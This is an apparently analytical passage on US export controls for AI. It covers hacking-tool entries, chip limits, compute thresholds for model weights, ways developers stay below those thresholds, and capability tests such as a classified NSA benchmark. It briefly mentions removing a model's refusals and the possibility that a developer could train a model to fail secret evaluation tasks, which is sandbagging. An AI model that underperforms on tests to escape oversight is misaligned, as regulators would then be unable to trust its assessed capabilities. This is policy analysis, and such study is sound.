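BIS went further in the same direction when it published its new rule on 21 October 2021. The rule added 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c to the US list and created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which permits exports to most destinations without an application. After companies asked for more time, BIS postponed the rule from 19 January to 7 March 2022, when it took effect (*Information Security Controls*, 2022).

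Suppose an American firm sells a penetration-testing platform that falls under 4D004. Under ACE, it can sell the platform to a private company in France without a licence. It can also sell to a privately owned bank in China, because banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies get favourable treatment even in countries that the United States regards as a security concern. A Chinese software company can receive the platform without a licence to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident, but not to improve its security in general. A Chinese ministry cannot receive it under ACE, even to respond to an attack.

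Whoever the buyer is, the exporter also cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorisation. That authorisation distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, and nobody could tell by examining the software whether the owner had given it.

BIS expected the 2021 rule to have little effect on trade. It estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for ACE and about 50 would need a licence, though it based these figures on broad trade statistics because it had no data on the newly listed goods. It received only 12 comments on the rule. Part of the 2015 uproar had therefore been about needing a licence to export almost anywhere, and BIS could ease that requirement without describing hacking tools any better.

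Some of the old difficulties remained. Commenters pointed out that researchers also routinely share exploits with people who are not responsible for fixing any particular flaw. Others warned that companies would have to check whether a foreign bug hunter worked for a government before talking to them. In its May 2022 final rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to make such checks and kept the requirement. It also declined to widen the exemptions, arguing that much of the information people were worried about was not controlled anyway.

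### Where the wording leaves gaps

BIS explained how it reads the entries in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). Its answers draw some surprisingly fine distinctions.

| Item | Position under the intrusion-software entries |
|---|---|
| A working exploit | Outside |
| A platform specially designed to launch exploits | Inside, under 4A005 or 4D004 |
| Unpublished know-how for developing exploits | Inside, under 4E001.c, unless someone shares it to fix a flaw or handle an incident |
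| A scanner that finds flaws without exploiting them | Outside |
| A testing tool not designed to avoid detection | Outside |
| Publicly available software or know-how | Outside the export regulations altogether |

Some malware both hides on a target's computer and commands other malware. BIS treats such a program as intrusion software, which puts it outside 4D004. Read literally, this interpretation would let the maker of a command platform remove it from 4D004 by making it evade antivirus programs, which would also make it more dangerous. The State Department's munitions list may still cover military hacking tools, which would narrow this gap.

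Encryption can also change a tool's category. Much penetration-testing software encrypts its traffic, and BIS decided in 2021 that such software stays in the encryption entry, 5D002, as long as the encryption is usable, the opposite of what the 2015 proposal would have done. If the manufacturer removes the encryption or securely disables it, the same tool can move to 4D004. The two entries have different licence exceptions, and the one for encryption originally lacked the other's ban on sales to buyers the exporter knew were planning a break-in. A company could have avoided the ban by adding encryption to its hacking tool. BIS noticed the problem and copied the ban into the encryption exception in May 2022.

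### Is a general model "specially designed" to write exploits?

BIS has not published an analysis of whether 4D004 covers a general-purpose AI model, and it seems no law firm has either. Brockmann's work for SIPRI comes closest, but it deals with export lists in general, not this entry. The answer therefore has to come from the entry's wording.

If a company trained a general model that could write working exploits on request, many of those exploits would count as intrusion software, but the entries do not control intrusion software itself. The model would be controlled only if it were software "specially designed" or modified for the "generation" of intrusion software. The 2017 renegotiation kept the word "generation", which describes fairly well what a language model does.

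The "specially designed" requirement is harder to satisfy. BIS guidance applies the "peculiarly responsible" test to entries that name a particular function. A general model would probably fail that test, as the chatbot did, because it writes exploits largely with the same knowledge of programming and operating systems that it uses to repair ordinary code. The general-purpose release would probably apply too, so the model most likely falls outside 4D004, however good it is at hacking.

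The company's own records could weaken that conclusion. Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development, starting with the goals its developers set. If the records show that a team built training exercises around exploits and rewarded the model when its exploits worked, the company would find it harder to claim that it had no particular use in mind. It would presumably reply that exploits were one skill among thousands. The definition does not specify what share of a model's training must serve the controlled function.

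Versions of AI models tuned for security work are a closer case, and companies already offer them. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic had two versions of one class of model: Fable 5, with safeguards, for broad use, and Mythos 5, with some cybersecurity safeguards removed, for vetted organisations. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as a more permissive version of its latest model for vetted defenders.

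4D004 covers software that is "specially designed" or modified for the listed function. BIS puts defined terms in quotation marks, and in this entry the marks enclose "specially designed" but not "modified". The general-purpose release is part of the definition of "specially designed", so it arguably does not protect a model that a company has modified for that function. Extra training on writing exploits that evade detection would be a fairly clear example of modification. Removing refusals is less clear, since the model learns nothing new, but the company has still changed it so that users can get exploits out of it.

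A company would answer that it made the change to help defenders. That answer is weak because penetration testing products serve defenders too, and BIS treats many of them as covered by 4D004. A better defence is the exclusion for scanners, which should keep a version tuned only to find and patch flaws outside the control. But that boundary would be hard to maintain in practice, because a good test of a patch often has to attempt the attack that the patch should stop. Moussouris, who opposes export controls on these models, argues that finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix are a single defensive routine, and that developers cannot remove the ability without making a model worse at repairs.

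On this reading, tuning moves a model from probably outside the entry to arguably inside it. The result is awkward, because a powerful general model could remain unlisted while a weaker one became listed after a small amount of extra training. Developers could also keep a model from counting as "modified" by using a separate program to screen users' requests, which they could switch off for chosen customers without changing the model.

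Under 4E001.c, which controls know-how, a model's explanation of how to develop a new exploit could be controlled technology, even though the finished exploit would not be. The same explanation would be exempt if it went to the team repairing the flaw. To apply the rule, a company would need to know who was asking and what they meant to do with the answer.

The control would have little effect even on a model that clearly fell under 4D004. ACE would let the company send it to most private customers, and publishing the weights would probably take it out of the regulations. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive a copy. In its 2022 guidance, BIS says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three opinions, from 2009, 2011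 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software the same way. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, fearing what they could do in a cyberattack, it cited its powers over emerging technologies and military-intelligence users, not the hacking-tool entries.

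## How well do rules based on chips, training compute and model weights hold?

Artifact triggers are attractive mainly because officials can apply them without judging a developer's intent, as they must when they apply the hacking-tool entries to an AI model. They can look up the speed of a chip or count the operations in a training run. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have all used artifact triggers for AI.

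### What counting offers

Developers set a compute budget at the outset, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, notes. A government can therefore ask for security measures before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) concedes that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct. But by the time tests reveal those abilities, a thief may already have the weights.

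Hardware is also easier to monitor than software. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs, which need huge, visible data centres. Those companies can also afford the paperwork, and developers below the threshold have none to do.

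Limits on training compute have another advantage over the key-length limits on encryption. A developer who cuts a training run short to stay under a limit normally gets a worse model, which is roughly what the rule was meant to achieve, whereas a programmer could easily shorten an encryption key and lengthen it again later.

### A speed limit that kept moving

The United States had already tried to control computer exports by speed, which in the 1990s it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia could get a computer of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence. Within a few years ordinary desktop machines were that fast, and in 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 with pictures of tanks because the computer had exceeded an export limit. Officials raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, 85,000 in January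 2001 and 190,000 a year later.

Auditors for Congress found a more basic fault in December 2000. The limit applied to individual machines, so a buyer could exceed it by linking many uncontrolled computers. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops, and set the main limit at 0.75. That limit soon had to rise too, and the export rules BIS printed in January 2025 contain limits of 24 and 70.

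These increases were not all failures, because the limit was meant to separate unusual computers from common ones and had to rise as common ones improved. But officials were always reacting to the market, and each increase lifted restrictions on machines they had recently thought dangerous.

### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of AI chips to China based on their processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Officials calculate processing power by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second.

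The A100 from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was just above both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link. The H800, a version of its stronger H100, followed in 2023.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? |
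|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia was obeying the law, but the law restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so the company could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss least.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and introduced performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip now fell into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if it scored 4,800 or more, or scored 1,600 or more and had a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling smaller chips. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6, so it would need a licence.

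BIS also defined a second class, 3A090.b, for slower chips. It covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, as long as the density is below 5.92. Nvidia responded with the H20, a full-sized chip with much of its processing power disabled. Its score of 2,368 was just below the first group's minimum of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the second group's minimum of 3.2.

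The H20 was poor for training but good for running finished models, which often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 read memory faster than an H100 did, and BIS had set no limit on that speed in the entry. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20. That summer the government agreed to grant such licences.

Nine months after the letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to send certain much stronger chips to China. Officials now review applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and reads memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names two chips that qualify: Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. BIS seems to have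 set the new limits to fit existing products.

The January 2026 rule kept the 4,800 limit, so the H200 still needs a licence. It changed only the duty that applies to chips above the limit, which made a sale possible where refusal had been almost certain. The conditions are fairly demanding. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. BIS is thus relaxing the control while still using the best feature of an artifact trigger, which is that outsiders can check the measurement.

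### Buying computing time instead of chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to use one in another country. In 2025 BIS cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. In response, the Diffusion Rule set out a worldwide licence requirement and quotas, which BIS measured with the same processing score it used for single chips. Most countries outside a group of close partners would each have had an allowance of 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) mocked the rule for giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance.

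The quotas did include one sensible way to keep limits from going out of date. Approved data-centre operators had an allowance for each country that grew on a published schedule, from 633 million points in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS set the increases to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Companies would have known the limits in advance, but the limits depended on a forecast, and BIS never enforced them.

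By late 2026 the US government was trying to restrict rented computing time directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

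The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers, because buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also narrowed the ways to rebut a presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a when foundries make them for designers BIS has not approved. The presumption shifts the risk of a doubtful classification onto the companies making the chips.

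The chip limits have lasted, but with considerable support from other rules. The processing score still determines which hardware the limits cover, but whether a transaction needs a licence now also depends on who owns the customer, who rents the machine and how much computing time they get, none of which can be measured by testing a chip.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is a measure of work done, so officials cannot read it from a specification sheet. There is a simple way to estimate it, which BIS derives in a note to its entry for model weights. Passing one piece of data forward through a model takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or learned number. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece of data:

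training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers divide text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is 1.8 times the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but only 18 percent of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. It could stay just under the EU threshold by stopping at 8.3 trillion, but the model would be weaker.

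The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used it in export controls on model weights, and California later combined it with a revenue test. BIS chose 10^26 partly because weaker models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Its experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

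The estimate works best for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, but many models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If we correctly count only the parameters in use, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below the European line. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, about six times the line. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, is even harder to fit into the formula because the attempts also take computing power.

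Training compute is also hard to check. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, but can't tell from them how many tokens the developer used in training. For that, an inspector needs the training logs, the cloud bills or the developer's word.

### The export entry for model weights

The January 2025 export entry, ECCN 4E091, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Every round of training counted towards it, but collecting and preparing the data did not. Because control depended on how the model weights had been trained, one file could be controlled while another of the same size and format was not. Copies of a controlled file remained controlled wherever they went.

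BIS wanted to control weights because a thief can copy them instantly, use them permanently, and remove the safeguards more easily than a customer using the model over the internet. The rule put no new restrictions on access through an app or a programming interface. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but companies from the United States and 18 partner countries were exempt if they met security conditions. Officials would presume denial for most other applications. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used listed chips or computers subject to US export rules.

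The entry did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the benefits of publishing them, including those to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now. Controlling closed models that were no better than what anyone could download would then have been pointless, so BIS let the threshold rise as open-weight models improved.

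The floating part exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced open-weight model. Officials would identify that open-weight model using a collection of widely used benchmarks, then estimate the operations needed to match it with the most efficient published methods. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. A foreign laboratory could thus release an American company's weights from control by publishing a good enough open-weight model.

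BIS described this exemption differently in two parts of the same document. The introduction says that it covers closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the entry itself compares training operations. Suppose that matching the best open model would take 8 × 10^25 operations, and that an inefficient developer has used 1.2 × 10^26 on a closed model that performs worse. The introduction's description would exempt the closed model, but the entry is the binding text, so the developer could need a licence for weights that a thief would have little reason to steal, since better ones are openly available.

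BIS also specified that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved. That gave companies certainty and meant the threshold could only go up.

### A test of the rule for derived models

Many companies start with an open-weight model and train it further for their own purposes. BIS did not want a little extra training to subject such a model to controls, so the entry exempted models derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the number used for the floating threshold.

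The table applies the rule to five invented cases. All figures are in units of 10^25 operations, so the basic threshold is 10.

| Open model's training | Training added | Needed to match the best open model | Extra training allowed | Is the result controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | No, because the total of 7 is below 10 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 8 | 2.5 | No, although the total is 10.2 |
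| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 5 | No |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 5 | Yes |

In the second case, the introduction to the rule sets the allowance at 2 × 10^25, not 2.5 × 10^25, which would leave the model controlled. The entry again prevails, but a company that had read only the introduction would have applied for a licence it did not need.

Lawyers could also disagree about what the 25 percent is a share of. The National Law Review describes it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The entry refers instead to the operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train that model. If the open model took 2 × 10^26 operations but a better method could match it with 1.2 × 10^26, a company could add 5 × 10^25 operations on the first reading and 3 × 10^25 on the second. A third version, in a part of the rule that AGORA's *AI Diffusion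 Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, allowed approved data centres to fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 percent of that model's own training operations.

The allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations was generous, because it let a company add more training than the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example received in total. A company could also publish its result and start again with a fresh allowance, though it would be giving away everything except the last stage. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 set a similar rule. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

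### The entry's legal status after May 2025

The rule remained legally in effect, though unenforced, until its repeal in November 2026. In May 2025 the Commerce Department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of its announcement and "initiated" one in the PDF. The PDF wording was accurate, since the department told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process.

GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but that the order to staff not to enforce the rule was. The order itself counted as a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In the meantime, a company that sent 4E091 weights abroad without a required licence would have been breaking a rule still in force, and its only protection would have been a press release.

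The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in June 2026 that the pause applied only to the rule's new requirements for particular destinations. Older licence requirements for chips still applied to any buyer headquartered in China, even if the buyer was located elsewhere. Some exporters thought the announcement covered more than it did.

### Ways to get more from less training

While 4E091 was going through these changes, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos described how developers could stay below any training compute threshold like the one it uses. Their paper, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lists four techniques that can preserve or improve a model's abilities with less training compute.

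Fine-tuning is the simplest way to improve a finished model with little additional training. A developer briefly trains the model on a narrower set of examples, which can make it much better at one kind of task. A rule that adds up all training compute will count fine-tuning, but it adds only a tiny share to the total.

Developers can also reuse components. A company that wants a chatbot to interpret images can attach an image model that someone else has trained, then train only the connection between the two. The wording of the rule determines whether the compute used to train the image model counts. In model expansion, the developer trains a small model, enlarges it by adding layers or widening the existing ones, and continues training. The large model starts with what the small one has learned, so the whole process takes fewer operations than training the large one from scratch. The total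 is therefore lower even if the rule counts both stages.

The last technique is to use more compute when running the model. A model can reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and select the best. For the 200-billion-parameter model, generating a million tokens of reasoning takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, one 45-millionth of the compute used to train it. A user with a hard problem can use many times that amount, and none of it is included in a threshold based on training compute.

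Distillation is probably the most awkward case for regulators. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. The model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

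The extra training used very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/30,000 of the allowance for derived models in 4E091.

BIS anticipated distillation and wrote a rule for it. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's whole training run. Suppose a teacher with unpublished weights took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and a student took 2 × 10^25. If 15 percent of the student's training operations involved the teacher's unpublished outputs, the student's official total would exceed 1.1 × 10^26 and it would be controlled, but at 9 percent its total would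 stay at 2 × 10^25.

This rule was a serious attempt to count inherited ability, and it would have covered a student model that learned mainly from one teacher model. It would not have covered DeepSeek's method, even with a closed teacher, because the teacher's examples made up far less than 1 percent of the student's total training. A developer could also have avoided the rule by publishing the generated data. A company that distils a competitor's model is also unlikely to know how much compute the competitor used, so it could not have calculated the total accurately.

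### Does compute still predict ability?

Over long periods, training compute tracks capability. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and it is clearly more capable. But BIS relied on a narrower consensus, that more compute improves performance for a given model architecture. A legal threshold has to compare models with different architectures, data and training methods.

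Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations when BIS issued its rule in January 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 by the time of the repeal. As computers got faster, the limits on encryption key length lost value in much the same way.

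A company can train a better model with less compute than it used for the previous one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was stronger on most tests, so a regulator using compute alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 was apparently stronger because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, since reinforcement learning also improves with scale and OpenAI was building much larger data centres.

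DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case for artifact triggers. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 chip limits, and used about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. V3 therefore fell outside both the chip rule and the compute rule, yet it competed with leading closed models of the time and became the base for R1. The rules still constrained DeepSeek, since slower links between chips forced its engineers to work around the hardware, and a company with more chips could have done more with the same methods.

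### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs. Belfield similarly wants the threshold to lead to risk assessments and independent tests. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer tests it and nothing more is required.

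That is a good defence of a threshold that leads to testing, but a weaker defence of 4E091, where exceeding the threshold immediately triggered a licence requirement and, for many destinations, a probable refusal. BIS called compute only a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they appeared, but the entry had no second stage where a developer could show that a large model was harmless.

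A compute threshold also has to exclude only models that are safe to ignore. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no scrutiny unless another rule requires it, and techniques for saving compute all make models below the threshold stronger. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less effective if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

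Regulators also have to choose whether to raise or lower the compute threshold over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it continues to cover only a few frontier models. To keep covering the same dangerous abilities, it would have to fall as training became more efficient, and it would soon cover universities and small companies. BIS chose to let it rise because it considered controlling an ability futile once anyone can download a model that has it. That may be right for an export rule, which can only keep weights from people who don't already have something as good. A safety regulator cannot disregard an ability so easily, because a model that helps people build weapons is still just as dangerous when it is a year behind the frontier.

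## Can a rule be triggered by what a model is able to do?

A regulator who fears that a model will help someone build a weapon could test it for that ability instead of counting the operations used to train it. This kind of capability trigger is tied directly to the danger. Methods such as distillation and longer reasoning weaken compute thresholds, but a test can still detect the abilities they produce. The regulator doesn't need to know how much compute went into training a teacher model, or lower the threshold every year as training becomes more efficient. The developer's purpose, which matters so much under the hacking-tool entries, also becomes irrelevant.

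Evidence from December 2026 made this case much stronger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that California and New York both use 10^26 in their laws on frontier models. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that number. A competent test of finished models would catch such a developer, which a compute threshold could miss entirely.

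### From an ability to a pass mark

To write a rule triggered by what a model can do, a government has to choose an ability, build a test for it, set the score that triggers the rule, and decide who runs the test and when. Each step leaves room for dispute that a physical measurement, such as a pressure reading, does not.

"Hacking" is too vague to test, because finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving through a company's network unnoticed are separate skills. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, but nobody can run the equivalent check for biological weapons, so testers need a substitute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. This test measures something much closer to the harm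 than a written quiz does, but it takes time, and the result depends on which novices take part.

The score also depends partly on chance. Suppose a regulator writes 200 hacking tasks and covers any model that solves at least half. For a model at the threshold, chance alone produces a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200). The model could score 47 percent on one set of tasks and 53 percent on another that is equally hard.

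Tests also become less able to tell the best models apart as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93, because roughly 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Such a test still works as a trigger if the regulator wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. If it wants to cover only the most dangerous few, it has to keep writing harder tests, and each new test will put some unchanged models in a different category.

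Several developers already apply capability triggers to themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks connect test results to decisions about developing or releasing the model. But the company chooses and grades the test, and it can revise the framework if the result is unfavorable.

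### A classified benchmark

The US government adopted its own capability trigger on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unexpectedly good at finding flaws in widely used software. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed by President Trump, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, among others.

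The duty that follows is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Trump called off its signing hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

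The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label, which the NSA applies using a test they can neither see nor contest. The order supports him on this point. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and a standard closing clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

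There are still good reasons to keep the test secret. If officials built tasks around unrepaired flaws, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, raising its scores without much improving its general skill, or train it to fail exactly those tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and suggests adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether officials are reviewing their models. That seems a sensible compromise, though McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to base the screen on capability rather than compute.

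A secret threshold is hard for companies to evade but very easy for the government to change. The NSA could raise or lower its cyber threshold, and so reclassify a model, without anyone outside the government noticing. Commerce, by contrast, announced that it was abandoning the export entry for model weights.

The trigger is also narrow. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and of a model's ability to speed up AI research. Joe O'Brien worries about models that are never released. Companies usually use their strongest models internally first, and may keep some of them internal permanently. The 30-day period leads up to a planned release to partners, so it has no obvious start when no release is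 planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the more basic risks that major developers could decline to take part or that officials could set the criteria too narrowly.

### The framework since August

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that it explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore knows who decides and roughly what they measure, but not the score or the list of covered models.

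The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". Its best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

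This is strong evidence that the government was controlling the timing of a release. It is weaker evidence about the capability trigger, because both events came before officials had finished the framework. Officials could restrict a model without first showing that it had reached a particular score. A developer may therefore care less about the published disclaimer and the secret benchmark than about what the Commerce Department did to its competitor.

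### A list of forbidden traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

Writing the traits into a statute solves some of the problems with the NSA's label, because developers could read the list and courts could interpret it. Banning precursors also lets the law take effect before anyone has built a superintelligent system, which is sensible if such a system would be hard to control.

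Such a rule is hard to apply because most abilities come in degrees. Current models can already plan, write software and help with AI research to some extent, so a court would need to know how much of an ability triggers the rule. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach existing systems. A numerical score could exclude them, but it would raise all the arguments about testing. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. That would replace a list of abilities with a single one, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work an AI system may do before it counts as the builder.

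### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested a numerical measure from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's own figures eight days earlier.

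Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01. Perplexity is the inverse of that product, averaged over the four tokens by taking the fourth root:

perplexity = (1 ÷ 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 3.16

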